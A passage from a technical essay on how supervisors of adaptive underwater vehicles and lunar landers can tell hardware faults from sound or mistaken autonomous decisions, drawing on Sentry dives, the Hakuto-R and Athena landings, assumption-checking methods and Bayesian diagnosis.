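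On the ship between dives, PHORTEX used the forecast to plan a route. It scaled preset lawnmower patterns to collect as many plume samples as possible within the limits of the vehicle and the ship's schedule. The Sentry engineers and the chief scientist needed each route about six hours before launch. They checked it and then loaded it into the vehicle as fixed waypoints.

Each dive was therefore a scripted mission, even though a probabilistic planner had written some of the scripts. The watchstander could compare the track with a list of turns, and anyone could consult the forecast to see why the route had been chosen. But because the mission was scripted, Sentry couldn't respond if the plume model was wrong.

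| Dive | Route | Hours | Readings in plume water | Farthest plume detection | Time with regular detections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Human design, including seafloor mapping | 21.3 | 22.3% | 300 m | 52% |
| 2 | Human design, plume only | 21.0 | 10.9% | 900 m | 43% |
| 3, human part | Lawnmowers over the known vent | 8.2 | 42.3% | 250 m | 49% |
| 3, PHORTEX part | Scaled patterns | 14.0 | 41.5% | 600 m | 93% |
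| 4 | PHORTEX, scaled patterns | 9.9 | 12.8% | 450 m | 40% |

"Regular detections" means hours in which at least a tenth of the readings came from plume water. Preston concludes that PHORTEX found about as much plume water as the human experts and spread its samples better in space and time. The third dive supports this most clearly. The human and PHORTEX routes found plume water equally often, but PHORTEX found it farther away and in nearly every hour. However, the human part of that dive was a deliberately simple survey over the vent. On the second dive, which scientists designed for the plume, it was detected farther out than on any PHORTEX route.

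The dives also differed in length and took place at different stages of the tide, and nobody knows how much plume water there was to find. PHORTEX planned its last dive from data that were about a week old, yet that dive had a slightly higher share of plume readings than the second. This is encouraging for the forecast, but four dives are too few to show how much better the method is.

### Trigger rules

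A vehicle can adapt its route with a much simpler method. Ferri, Jakuba and Yoerger (2010), in *A novel trigger-based method for hydrothermal vents prospecting using an autonomous underwater robot*, proposed a rule for the Autonomous Benthic Explorer (ABE), an earlier Woods Hole vehicle. ABE had found new vent fields by flying three surveys, each deeper and more closely targeted than the one before. Under the new rule, the vehicle would start the highest survey along preset lines but leave them to collect more data nearby when its readings met certain criteria. The threshold for leaving would change during the mission to suit conditions at the site. The researchers tested the rule on data from past ABE missions.

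A detour is harder to explain when the threshold changes during a dive, because the same reading might divert the vehicle in the second hour but not in the tenth. The vehicle could still report its current threshold in a few bytes, whereas a planner such as PLUMES bases each choice on a whole map of estimates and uncertainties.

A trigger rule is simple, but it responds only to signals the vehicle has already detected. On its own, it would not send the vehicle east for a reading that might distinguish between two possible vents. Choosing the signal and the threshold can also be difficult. NOAA Ocean Exploration reports that in the 2024 test with Sentry at Vailulu'u, sudden drops in oxidation-reduction potential, a measure of how chemically reactive the water is, were the most reliable sign of a vent. Such a drop would make a natural trigger, but the test also showed that these indicators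 can vary greatly with depth.

### Trials at sea and in simulation

Some underwater vehicles have already chosen their own waypoints in coastal waters. Fossum, Travelletti and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Excursion Sets of Vector-Valued Gaussian Random Fields for Autonomous Ocean Sampling*, sent one to map the edge of a river plume at Trondheim, Norway. Its onboard computer couldn't run a full ocean model, so the vehicle modelled temperature and salinity with a Gaussian process. At each waypoint it updated the model and picked the next waypoint, looking a single step ahead. *Toward adaptive robotic sampling of phytoplankton in the coastal ocean* describes field tests at Runde, also in Norway, in which a vehicle used a similar onboard model to find and follow an underwater layer rich in chlorophyll.

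Fossum and colleagues point out that in a Gaussian process with fixed settings, the uncertainty at each place depends on where the vehicle has taken measurements, not on what it measured. If a planner is designed only to reduce that uncertainty, a supervisor who knows the vehicle's position can work out its route without any readings. If the planner is designed to find high values or a boundary, the supervisor needs the readings as well. The choice of reward therefore affects how much telemetry a supervisor needs to explain a turn.

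Recent field trials differ in how much the vehicle decides. Mendes, Duarte and colleagues, in *Toward Ocean Model-Driven Robotic Exploration* (2026), used several underwater vehicles off Nazaré, Portugal, in autumn 2024. Each day, a statistical model mapped where its temperature forecast for the next day was most uncertain. Software on shore then planned routes through those areas, and the vehicles' measurements went into the following forecast. The system adapted from day to day, as PHORTEX had done from dive to dive, but the vehicles followed routes their supervisors already had.

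Beaudin, Kristiansen and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Step Gaussian Process Propagation for Adaptive Path Planning*, let the plan change at every waypoint. They tested their planner in simulation and on an autonomous surface vessel that mapped algal blooms. It tries to decide whether the chlorophyll at each place is above a threshold *θ*, and estimates its chance of being wrong as

*p*(*x*) = Φ(−|*μ*(*x*) − *θ*| / *σ*(*x*))

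where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The chance of error is highest, at one half, where the estimate equals the threshold. The planner therefore has reason to send the vessel along the edge of a bloom and past its centre, which could look like a failure to find it.

Many earlier planners choose several future waypoints without calculating how a reading at one would change what is worth measuring at the next. Beaudin and colleagues include that effect and report more accurate maps than short-sighted planning produced from the same number of samples. However, their vessel works at the surface, where satellite data are much easier to obtain than underwater.

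*Informative Path Planning with Guaranteed Estimation Uncertainty* (2026) describes another trial, in which a six-flippered robot swam half a metre below the surface in a marine reserve in Barbados, along a path that a laptop had calculated beforehand. The robot made no decisions about its route, but it strayed noticeably from the path. The researchers attributed this to strong currents and a planner that had ignored the limits on how the robot could move. A supervisor who saw only the track, and thought the robot was choosing its course as it went, might have looked for a scientific reason for the bends.

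Currents can also affect a planner's choices if it accounts for them. According to *Long-Term Mapping of the Douro River Plume with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the water at the mouth of the Douro river in Portugal can move faster than one metre per second, the normal speed of the vehicles meant to map it. A vehicle there may be unable to take the direct route to its target, so its heading is a poor guide to its destination.

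Simulation allows much fairer comparisons between planners than the sea does. At sea, the tide was different on each of Sentry's four dives in the Guaymas Basin. *Closed-Loop Adaptive Sampling on a Generative Ocean Model* (2026) compares two adaptive strategies with a lawnmower survey, random movement and staying put. It covers 1,800 simulated ten-day missions, based on reconstructions of past conditions in two ocean regions, and the random elements are the same for every strategy. But a simulation includes only the currents, sensor errors and breakdowns that its designers put into it.

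## Faults, sound decisions and mistaken decisions

Kinsey asked whether a sudden turn southwest was a malfunction or part of the decision tree. The turn could also be a mistaken decision. A vehicle can turn the wrong way even when every part works as its engineers intended, because its world model doesn't match the sea.

A fault is a defect or failure that stops hardware or software from working as designed, such as the fin motor that failed on one Sentry dive in Lindzey's account. When a vehicle chooses as designed, its decision is sound if its world model is adequate for that choice and mistaken if the model is wrong in a way that matters.

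Faults, mistaken decisions and sound decisions call for different responses. A crew can fix a fault such as a broken fin motor by replacing the part. Replacing parts does not correct a mistaken decision, which a second vehicle with the same software would also make. A sound decision needs no correction, and a supervisor who overrules one may miss what the vehicle was about to find.

### When the turn southwest is a mistake

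In the earlier example, the vehicle turned because a chemical signal raised the probability it assigned to a vent in the southwest from 0.3 to 0.63. Its model gave the signal a probability of 0.8 if the vent lay southwest and 0.2 if it did not.

Now suppose that currents carry fluid from both places past the vehicle, so that the signal has a probability of 0.5 wherever the vent is. Bayes' rule then gives

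*P*(southwest | signal) = (0.3 × 0.5) / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.3

The signal is not evidence for either place, so the belief should have stayed at 0.3 and the vehicle should have kept going north. Its sensor worked, its arithmetic was right and its planner picked the more likely place according to its belief. The only error was in the two probabilities that linked the signal to the vent.

A smaller error might have done no harm. The vehicle turns when its belief in southwest passes 0.5, so the turn is right whenever the signal is really more than 7/3 (about 2.3) times as likely from a southwest vent. In the table below, the vehicle always uses the probabilities in the top row, while the true ones vary.

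| True probability of signal, vent southwest | True probability of signal, vent north | Correct belief in southwest | The turn is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.63 | Sound |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.56 | Sound, despite the error |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.46 | Mistaken |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.30 | Mistaken |

The outcome of a dive is not enough to tell whether a decision was sound or mistaken. The mistaken turn in the bottom row still leads to the vent 30 percent of the time, and the sound turn in the top row misses it 37 percent of the time.

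The vehicle's log may not show whether the turn was a mistake, either. After recovery, the crew would find the same three entries whether the model was right or wrong: the signal, the jump to 0.63 and the turn. They could see from these why the vehicle turned, but they would need to know what the current was doing to judge whether it should have.

### Design errors and programmed aborts

A design error counts as a fault when engineers build something that departs from their design. If they build exactly what they intended, but based the design on a wrong idea of the world, the vehicle will make mistaken decisions.

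Both things happened to Odysseus, a lander that the Houston company Intuitive Machines sent to the Moon in February 2024. *Getting Back Up*, by Crain, Fischer and colleagues, gives the company's own account. The fault was that the cable to the lander's laser rangefinders did not complete the circuit that fires the lasers, so the rangefinders could not measure its height.

The other problem involved the star trackers, cameras that work out a spacecraft's orientation from the stars. Each reading is a quaternion, a set of four numbers that together should have a length of exactly 1. The software accepted a deviation of up to 0.002, a limit the team had tested under the real sky. In flight the deviation was 0.003, and the software rejected usable readings. The lander could not update its orientation and drifted with its engine pointing almost at the Sun and its solar panels generating very little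 power. The operators found the cause in the telemetry, turned the lander by command and later sent a software patch. The limit had worked as designed, so rejecting the readings was a mistaken decision rather than a fault.

The engineers designed the lander to land safely, but if anything that prevented this counted as a departure from the design, every failure would be a fault, and the word would no longer help anyone decide what to change. A correct cable would have fixed the rangefinders, but a new computer with the same software would still have rejected the same star readings. Usage varies, however, and *Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking* (Cao, Gautam and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work that recognises "contextual faults" as well as component failures.

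A programmed abort is a decision, though people often associate the word "abort" with a breakdown. Of the conditions that make Sentry's software drop its weights, only the failure of a critical program is itself a fault. A low battery is normal at the end of a long dive, and Sentry can run out of survey lines on a dive that went well if the ship is late. A watchstander who sees Sentry rising early can infer that one of these conditions may have been met, but not that something broke. If a faulty gauge read 8 percent when the battery was half full, the abort would be a mistaken decision caused by a fault.

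### Four ways a world model can be wrong

A world model may contain the right quantities with the wrong values, as with the star-tracker limit. Such errors are often easy to fix once someone has found them. For its next lander, Intuitive Machines loosened the limit and made it a setting that operators could change.

If a model's structure is wrong, changing its values will not fix it. A plume model that leaves out the current might assign fixed probabilities to a chemical signal, but whatever their values, they would be wrong at some stage of the tide. The same bad turn southwest could therefore come from a model that has the wrong current speed or from one that has no current. Engineers could correct the speed by entering a new number, but they would have to rebuild the model to add a current.

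A model may also lack context that somebody had or could have obtained. For example, a turbidity sensor might detect mud that another vehicle has just stirred up. People on the ship would know about the other vehicle, but the software might have no data on it.

Finally, the software may accept bad sensor data as true. If a false reading enters an otherwise adequate model of the surroundings, the vehicle may make a mistaken decision even when every later calculation is correct.

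Preston and colleagues point out that scientific models are always imperfect. They worry most that a planner with too much confidence in a wrong model may send a vehicle on a route that misses the plume altogether. They call for planners that tolerate such errors, or that guarantee results at least as good as a simple survey's.

### Sentry's false position and missing altitude

Lindzey reports that on one dive, a single corrupted bit in a sensor reading made Sentry's position estimate unstable, and the vehicle ran away. The watchstander recognised the problem and intervened. Lindzey doesn't say which sensor was involved or how far the vehicle went, but the way Sentry estimates its position may explain how such a small error could have this effect.

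Near the seabed, Sentry's software combines measurements of speed, depth, acceleration and orientation in a Kalman filter. This is a method that predicts the next value of a quantity and then uses each new reading to correct the prediction:

new estimate = prediction + *K* × (reading − prediction)

The number *K* sets how much the filter relies on the reading. Suppose *K* is 0.2 and the filter predicts a value of 2,000. A reading of 2,001 would move the estimate to 2,000.2. But one wrong bit in the binary reading can add 16,384 to it, which would move the estimate by nearly 3,300. If the vehicle then used this false position to correct its course, it would move away from its survey line.

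The corrupted bit was a fault, but the steering that followed was a mistaken decision, because the software worked as its designers intended but used incorrect position data. An incident can therefore involve both, and a supervisor who identifies one may not have explained the whole event.

Sentry can also go wrong when a reading is missing. During a descent, noise in the Doppler velocity log sometimes makes the software detect a seabed that isn't there. Sentry then drops its descent weights too early and switches to bottom-following mode. Lindzey defends the simple detection rule because dropping the weights early is much better than hitting the seabed at speed. A rule can be sensible overall and still produce mistaken decisions on some dives.

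In bottom-following mode, Sentry needs to know its altitude. The instrument gives no altitude when the seabed is too far away, but it may also give none when the seabed is too close. These cases call for opposite actions, and the software can't always tell them apart. The missing reading doesn't favour either explanation, just as the chemical signal was equally likely to have come from either vent. The operator has the context to decide. On a descent the vehicle still has to go deeper, so the operator commands it to drive down.

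One protection against a corrupted bit is to reject any reading that differs too much from the prediction. This rule would probably have stopped a wild value like the one in the example, but a similar rule led to the loss of a Moon lander.

### Hakuto-R Mission 1

The Japanese company ispace (2023) published its analysis a month after losing its first lander. The lander began its descent at 00:40 Japan time on 26 April 2023, about 100 kilometres above the Moon. On the way to the landing site, it passed over a cliff about 3 kilometres high at the rim of a crater, and the altitude its sensor measured rose sharply as the ground dropped away.

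The measured altitude now differed from the software's estimate by more than the engineers had allowed for. The software treated the difference as a sensor failure and from then on blocked the sensor's altitude readings. At about 1:43, the scheduled landing time, the lander was upright and descending at less than one metre a second, as planned for touchdown. The software estimated the lander's altitude as zero, but the lander was about 5 kilometres up. It continued down slowly until it ran out of fuel, and then it probably fell. A fall from the full 5 kilometres would have ended at about 127 metres a second.

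ispace calls this the most likely explanation. Its report doesn't account for the difference between a 3-kilometre cliff and a 5-kilometre error. Deccan Herald's *Software glitch led to Japanese moon lander crash, finds investigation* adds that the rejected readings were correct and that the engine, altimeter and other hardware worked properly.

The engineers had included the filter to keep the lander stable if the altimeter failed, which made some sense. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one altimeter in a thousand fails during a descent, and that one route in a hundred thousand crosses a huge cliff that the engineers haven't allowed for. A sudden jump in the reading would then be a hundred times more likely to come from a broken altimeter than from such a cliff. But this route did cross a cliff, so the reading was bound to jump even if the altimeter was working.

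The company had changed the landing site after completing its critical design review in February 2021. Its many landing simulations did not adequately include the terrain along the new approach, so the lander lacked context that its engineers could have supplied. The filter made the error harder to correct because it checked the altimeter's readings against the estimate they were supposed to correct. After the first rejection, a correct reading would still have disagreed with the estimate.

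ispace wrote that the software "did not perform as expected." By the definitions used here it did perform as designed, and the lander made a mistaken decision. Replacing the altimeter would have changed nothing. The company instead planned to change the software and widen its simulations.

### Two more landings in 2025

The company's next lander, Resilience, also had trouble measuring its distance from the ground and crashed on 6 June 2025. This time the main cause was a fault. According to ispace (2025), valid readings from the laser rangefinder arrived too late for the lander to slow down enough. The investigators traced the problem to the rangefinder hardware and ruled out the guidance software, propulsion and power supply.

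They did not establish whether the rangefinder had deteriorated in flight or had never performed as well as the company expected. The second possibility is a borderline case of a fault, because if the rangefinder worked as designed, nothing on the lander broke and the engineers were wrong about what it could do.

That is roughly what happened to Athena, Intuitive Machines' second lander, in March 2025. Crain and colleagues report that its rangefinders fired correctly but returned noise, because in lunar conditions their detectors registered signals even when the laser was off. The team concluded that the root cause was that it had treated the rangefinder as a commercial "black-box" and had not tested it thoroughly enough.

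Athena entered the horizontal part of its descent with an altitude error of about 400 metres. It carried out the planned manoeuvre only 10 to 20 metres above the surface, until a landing leg struck a crater rim. The lander ended up on its side but operated for another 13 hours. It had followed its program correctly but with a badly wrong altitude, so the manoeuvre was a mistaken decision.

Athena's supervisors, however, knew about the problem. Over three orbits they had seen the rangefinder return either nothing or distances of less than a kilometre when the lander was an estimated 20 to 30 kilometres up. They could have kept working on the problem, but the crater maps the lander used to find its position did not cover later orbits. They chose to land while the maps were still useful and hoped the readings would improve near the ground. Unlike Sentry's watchstanders, who can correct their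 vehicle's position from the ship, Athena's operators had no comparable way to correct its altitude.

The company has not been entirely consistent about the causes. According to Spaceflight Now's *Intuitive Machines' CEO points to issues that prevented upright touchdown*, its chief executive, Steve Altemus, named difficult terrain and lighting and the tuning of crater recognition as well as the altimeter. In Gizmodo's *Intuitive Machines Reveals Why Its Moon Lander Faceplanted Into a Crater*, Altemus explains that the images used to make the maps were taken from an altitude of 100 kilometres. They did not show how craters look from lower down in the slanting light of the south pole, which is another case of missing context. However, Crain and colleagues report that crater tracking worked correctly down to less than 10 kilometres.

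### How a vehicle can check its own assumptions

Engineers could have written down many of these assumptions in advance, such as that the altimeter works, that the ground has no unexpected cliffs, and that a star reading deviates by no more than 0.002. In *A Method for Designing Autonomous Robots that Know Their Limits*, Gautam, Whiting and colleagues (2022) proposed that a robot continually check such a list as it works, a method they call assumption-alignment tracking.

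The designers first list the assumptions that each of the robot's decision-making algorithms makes about the robot's sensors, motors and surroundings, and about the algorithm's own results. For instance, a mapping program should not show a fixed wall in a new place every second. The designers then write a small program, called a checker, to test each assumption at every moment. The robot averages the checkers' outputs over time to smooth out noise.

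A violated assumption doesn't always ruin a task, so the robot compares its current pattern of violations with patterns from past runs. In the version that Cao and colleagues tested, it predicts its finishing time as

*T* = *t* + *C* × *η*

where *t* is the time already used, *C* is the time the rest of the task should take if every assumption holds, and *η* is the factor by which a similar past run exceeded its own plan. Suppose the robot has used 60 seconds, expects to need another 100 and has a limit of 200. A past run with *η* = 1.2 predicts a finish at 180 seconds, which is a success. One with *η* = 2 predicts 260 seconds, a failure. The robot gives more weight to the runs that resemble its situation most closely. If the runs that predict success hold three quarters of the weight, it puts its chance of success at 0.75.

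Gautam and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot that had to reach its charger in a maze within a time limit, guided by an overhead camera. Its software assumed, among other things, that the camera image was recent and had little noise, that nothing else in the maze was the same colour as the robot or the charger, and that the robot drove straight. They ran 41 simulations in each of four mazes. They degraded the camera image and altered the wheels' speed and steering. They used the runs from two mazes as past experience and tested the predictions in the other two.

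The more violations the checkers detected per unit of time, the longer the robot took. The correlation (1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship) was between 0.78 and 0.89 in the four mazes. The checkers also helped separate successful runs from failures early, before the robot's progress showed much about the outcome.

Cao and colleagues added a second simulated maze and a real robot arm that had to arrange nine blocks within 300 seconds. They also included "progress checkers," which measure how the task is going, for example by the robot's average speed, without accounting for why it succeeds or fails. When the researchers added noise to the simulated camera after 60 seconds, the prediction based on assumptions dropped at once. The prediction based on progress took much longer to change, because the robot had done well until then.

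The checkers' reports would be small enough to send to a supervisor over a poor link. Twenty-four yes-or-no results fit into three bytes, and Sentry's messages hold 64. But the checkers take a lot of work to write. In the first study, the robot's decision-making software took about 1,100 lines of code and the self-assessment took more than 2,700.

### Assumptions that nobody listed

The method can check only the assumptions that its designers noticed they were making. Israelsen and Ahmed (2024), in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, write that the number of assumptions behind a sophisticated system can be "staggeringly large." Cao and colleagues agree that listing all of them may be infeasible. Even a listed assumption may go unchecked. Gautam and colleagues knew that their software relied on the camera being in the right place, but found this too difficult to check.

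In one of Cao and colleagues' tests, a gap in the list delayed one prediction's response to collisions. The researchers added walls to the second maze after the robot's fifteenth move. A checker detected them on the next step and the predicted chance of success fell, but it soon recovered because the robot was still approaching its goal. From about step 29, the robot kept hitting a wall. The prediction based on assumptions did not respond until step 36 because no assumption checker covered collisions. The other prediction fell sharply because it used a progress checker that counted collisions.

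A checker can also fail. In a test with the robot arm, a person moved each block away just as the arm reached for it. The checker that should have detected a changing scene didn't work properly, and the prediction based on assumptions remained favourable for the whole 60 seconds. The progress checkers indicated a probable failure within 30 to 40 seconds. Cao and colleagues therefore recommend using both kinds, with progress checkers as a catch-all. Progress checkers are harder to use in exploration, where slow progress may only mean that no vent is nearby.

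The comparison with past runs can also produce wrong predictions. When the researchers damaged the simulated robot's steering more severely than in any earlier run, the checkers detected the violation, but the robot still predicted success for a long time. Cao, Crandall and Goodrich (2023), in *Improving Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment via Meta-Assessment*, added a second assessment that estimates whether the first is correct, partly from how much the present situation differs from past runs. A vehicle at an unexplored vent field would often be in a situation very different from all its past runs.

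An unlisted problem may still show up indirectly, because one violation often sets off several checkers. In the maze tests, camera noise often made the motors appear to be malfunctioning. This overlap makes a problem more likely to be noticed, but its cause harder to identify. Alex Phillips of the UK's National Oceanography Centre described a similar difficulty at sea to Marine Technology Reporter (2025). He said that when a vehicle won't climb or dive properly, the fault may be in the pitch sensor, the pressure sensor or something else. The filter on the first Hakuto-R lander was in effect an assumption checker too. It correctly detected that the altimeter and the estimate disagreed, but wrongly attributed the disagreement to the altimeter.

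Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2023), in *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents*, describe another approach, which does not need a list. The robot compares its observations with its model's predictions and reassesses its chances of success when a statistical test shows that the two differ too much. The researchers tested this on a simulated delivery task. The method could catch an unanticipated error if the error led to surprising observations.

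Such a test would probably not detect the mistaken turn southwest. The vehicle's wrong model gave the chemical signal a probability of 0.38 before the dive, so receiving it was not surprising. The vehicle or its supervisors would need other evidence, such as a measurement of the current, to discover the error.

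## Telling a fault from a decision with little data

To interpret one odd turn, a supervisor would want to know how often vehicles leave their plans, and why. *What Matters for Designing Reliable Systems* (Thierauf and Scheutz, 2026) reviews the reports of 445 Sentry dives up to 2024. The dives covered about 5,400 hours and more than 12,000 kilometres.

| Outcome | Dives | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No issues before, during or after the dive | 253 | 56.9% |
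| Deviation from the plan, but mission completed | 168 | 37.8% |
| Mission aborted mid-dive | 24 | 5.4% |

Sentry's operators write a short narrative of every dive. Thierauf and Scheutz used two language models, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.7, to classify these narratives using set questions, such as whether the mission had succeeded and whether hardware, software, the environment or a person had caused any trouble. The models fully agreed on 264 of 387 categorisations, and the researchers settled the other 123 by hand. When the models disagreed about the outcome, GPT-4o had labelled the dive a failure because something went wrong, while Claude had labelled it a success because the mission recovered. The researchers counted such dives as deviations. They checked only the disagreements, so any mistake that both models made is still in the figures.

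The last two rows add up to 43 percent, but this isn't a fault rate, because Thierauf and Scheutz count any departure from the plan as a "failure event." That includes bad weather that made the crew change the mission, survey points that planners had put in the wrong place, and dives that ran out of time because of other work on the cruise. The vehicle didn't break in any of these cases. The figure also excludes any fault that nobody noticed or wrote down.

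Mechanical and electrical failures were the most common, but no single cause accounted for a majority. The written record is often not enough to determine the cause. Thierauf and Scheutz give the example of a sensor that always stops working partway through a dive. Depth seems to be the cause, but someone may have set the sensor to switch off after a certain time. They conclude that establishing a cause generally requires access to the vehicle's systems while they are running.

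Griffiths, Millard and colleagues (2001), in *On the Reliability of the Autosub Autonomous Underwater Vehicle*, found 64 faults in the logs of 240 missions by the British vehicle between 1996 and 2000. Human error was the largest category, and failures "rarely involved the autonomous nature of the vehicle." Most were problems that any complicated marine machine might have. But Autosub followed scripts, with a few simple reactions such as changing track when the water became too shallow. It had few chances to choose badly, so the finding is weak evidence of how often an adaptive vehicle would do so. Two of Autosub's more serious incidents were collisions with the seabed while it was following the terrain, and the second left it trapped under an overhang. Griffiths and colleagues count these as faults, but they may have been mistaken decisions.

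Their study also shows when to be most suspicious. They fitted a curve to the distance Autosub travelled before a fault developed:

*F*(*x*) = 1 − exp(−(*x*/*α*)^*β*)

*F*(*x*) is the probability of a fault within *x* kilometres. For all the missions together, *α* was 403.9 kilometres and *β* was 0.678. A *β* below 1 means that the fault rate falls with distance. A fault in the next kilometre was about half as likely at 100 kilometres as at 10. The probability of a fault on a 150-kilometre mission was 0.40, but after 10 kilometres without a fault, the probability for the rest of the mission was 0.35. Other things being equal, an odd turn soon after launch is therefore more likely to come from a fault than the same turn hours later. New equipment can make faults more common again. Faults per mission rose from 0.13 to 0.58 in the last group of missions, when the team had just added a system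 for releasing a recovery float.

### Weighing three explanations

When an adaptive vehicle makes an unplanned turn, the cause may be a fault, a sound decision or a mistaken one. The supervisor can weigh these explanations with Bayes' rule, which the vehicle also uses to compare possible locations for a vent.

In this invented example, the starting probabilities are 0.2 for a fault, 0.6 for a sound decision and 0.2 for a mistaken one. The watchstander requests the state of the actuators, which is normal. A normal result has a probability of 0.9 if the vehicle chose the turn, wisely or not. If a fault caused the turn, the probability is 0.3 rather than zero, because the fault may lie in a sensor or program that the message doesn't cover. Multiplying each starting probability by the matching probability of a normal result gives 0.06, 0.54 and 0.18. Dividing each product by their total, 0.78,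 gives the second row of the table.

Next, the ship's instruments measure the current, and the result conflicts with the vehicle's plume model. The probability of such a conflict is 0.2 if the decision was sound, since an adequate model can still be slightly off, and 0.8 if the decision was mistaken. If a fault caused the turn, the model could be right or wrong, so the example uses 0.5.

| Evidence so far | Fault | Sound decision | Mistaken decision |
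|---|---|---|---|
| Only the turn | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Normal actuator data | 0.08 | 0.69 | 0.23 |
| Current conflicts with the plume model | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.51 |

The actuator data make a fault much less likely, but a sound decision remains three times as likely as a mistaken one. More data about the vehicle's health would not change that ratio, because a healthy vehicle's data look the same whether its world model is right or wrong. The measurement of the ocean current does change the ratio, because it provides independent evidence about the sea.

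The same arithmetic can help a supervisor decide what to check next. Once the actuator data has come back normal, a second normal result from an equally reliable health check would raise the probability of a sound decision only from 0.69 to 0.73. Measuring the current could raise it to 0.87 or lower it to 0.38, so the current is the better choice if there is time for only one more check.

If a second current measurement also conflicted with the model, the probability of a mistaken decision would rise to 0.76, provided the two measurements were independent. They would not be independent if both came from the same badly calibrated instrument.

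The starting probabilities are the weakest part of the calculation. A supervisor who began with a probability of 0.5 for a fault, and kept the same three-to-one ratio between sound and mistaken decisions, would end with 0.32, 0.29 and 0.39, which are too close together to identify the cause. Sentry's dive statistics can't supply better starting values, because they count departures of every kind per dive rather than the share of unplanned turns that faults cause, and because nearly all of those dives were scripted.

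The explanations can also overlap. On the dive when a corrupted bit made Sentry run away, a fault led to a mistaken decision. In this example, "fault" covers any turn caused by a fault, so the other two columns apply only to vehicles in working order.

### Comparing telemetry with simulated outcomes

A supervisor also needs to know how likely the telemetry would be under each explanation. Castano and colleagues would simulate their proposed Neptune probe's mission many times to estimate what to expect.

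Before sending the probe its goals, the team would list what might vary, such as the number of active plumes on Triton, the time each activity takes and the chance that a camera resets. Software would pick a value for each and simulate a spacecraft with the same planning software as the real one. It would repeat this thousands of times and group similar outcomes into clusters. The probe might find and photograph a plume in one cluster and lose time to a camera reset in another.

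When the real telemetry arrived, operators would look for the cluster that matched it best. They could then filter the event log for unexpected events and for predicted events that never happened. This might reveal the power problem from the earlier example, which could pass for routine rescheduling. The fault-protection software doesn't act during routine rescheduling, so a record of it acting would stand out if it reached Earth.

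The simulations can also provide rough odds. If 300 of 10,000 simulated runs resembled the telemetry because a camera had reset, and 100 because the planner had dropped a low-priority target, a reset would be three times as likely as a dropped target. This works only if the team has given each event a realistic chance of happening in the simulations. A fault that nobody thought to simulate would not appear in any cluster.

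Castano and colleagues tested the idea with six people, two of them from their own team. Over three days, the participants played scientists and operators, using mock-up screens controlled by a facilitator. The test included a camera reset that left the probe with pictures of only the lower-priority of its original targets. Participants generally completed their tasks. One engineer said that if the planner's own records never reached Earth, looking through the clusters "could give us a sense of what the onboard planner chose." This suggests that operators can follow the method, but a test with six people and mock-ups can't show how often it would lead to the right diagnosis. Castano and colleagues add that more complicated plans might produce 20 or more clusters, and making these meaningful will take further work.

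### A faulty sensor or a real event

Castano and colleagues also developed software that weighs explanations directly, using a factor graph. The graph is a network connecting unknown quantities, such as the strength of a magnetic field at each moment, with the evidence about them. Each connection, or factor, adds a penalty when the estimated values do not fit a measurement or a model of how the field normally changes. The software searches for the values with the lowest total penalty.

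To allow for a faulty sensor, the software solves the problem both with a suspicious reading and without it, then compares the total penalties. Suppose a magnetometer reads 100, 101, 141 and 102 in successive minutes, and the field usually changes by about 2 units a minute. Let the penalty for each change be (change/2)², and ignore small measurement errors. If all four readings are right, the field changed by 1, then 40, then −39, for a total penalty of about 781. Without the third reading, the field could have moved smoothly from 101 to 102, and the total penalty is less than 1.

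The software must also add a penalty for leaving out a reading, or it could discard every reading that doesn't fit. If one reading in a thousand is faulty, a suitable penalty is 2 ln 1000, or about 14. This is far below 781, so a faulty reading is the better explanation.

If the measured field instead jumps to 141 and stays near there, a real change adds one penalty of 400, while treating the readings as separate faults adds a penalty of 14 for each. After about 30 such readings, a real change becomes the better explanation. By contrast, the filter on the first Hakuto-R lander kept blocking its altimeter after one large disagreement. The magnetometer might also have shifted permanently, which would count as one fault with a single penalty of 14. Software that allowed for this would choose it over a real change however long the new readings lasted, and a second instrument would be needed to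 show that the field had really changed.

If the probe's detector reports no plumes on Triton, there may be none, or its detection threshold may be too high. To tell which without sending all the images to Earth over a slow link, Castano and colleagues propose combining the detector's known error rates, the expected frequency of plumes and the results of many observations.

For example, suppose the team expects a plume to be in view on 30 percent of passes. A working detector finds 90 percent of plumes, but one with a bad threshold finds only 5 percent. The team thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the threshold is bad. If false alarms are negligible, one pass without a detection raises that chance to about 7 percent, and ten in a row raise it to 51 percent.

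This result depends heavily on the expected frequency. If plumes were in view on only 5 percent of passes, a working detector would have a 63 percent chance of finding nothing in ten passes, and the team would have little reason to suspect it. Some scientists in the user study called such estimates somewhat arbitrary, since the models describe places that people know little about. Even one returned image of a plume that the detector had missed would be much stronger evidence of a fault. The study did not test the factor graphs, because they were not yet connected to the operators' displays.

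### Slowing Sentry down

Supervisors can also change something and see how the vehicle responds. On one dive that Lindzey describes, the watchstanders saw that Sentry was struggling to hold its altitude while travelling at 1 metre a second. They commanded a lower speed, which also switched the vehicle to a different control scheme, and it could then follow its planned lines. It finished only part of the survey, but the ship's crew didn't have to recover it in the middle of the night. After the recovery, the team found that one of the fin servos, the motors that turn the fins, had failed.

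The response to the lower speed helped narrow down the cause, since a broken altitude sensor, for example, would probably have caused trouble at either speed. But it didn't identify the servo. Thierauf and Scheutz quote a report of another dive on which Sentry had control problems above 0.6 metres a second and its track wandered considerably. A methane sensor on the vehicle's recovery hook had caused those problems by creating uneven drag. The team decided to limit the following surveys to 0.6 metres a second.

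Going slower was a sensible response to both problems, so an improvement at low speed could not show which one the vehicle had. Watchstanders can request the actuator status, which might have distinguished the two problems if it showed that one fin was not following its commands. Lindzey doesn't say whether anyone requested it on the dive with the failed servo. The watchstanders could save part of the survey without knowing the cause, but they needed to know it before the next dive, since a new servo would not reduce drag.

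### The Remote Agent on Deep Space 1

In May 1999, the team running Deep Space 1, a NASA spacecraft for testing new technology, faced three surprises in five days. They had given control of the spacecraft to Remote Agent, a program that made its own plans to achieve goals set by people. Its planner drew up each plan, its executive carried it out by sending commands to the rest of the spacecraft, and a diagnosis program called Livingstone worked out the condition of the hardware.

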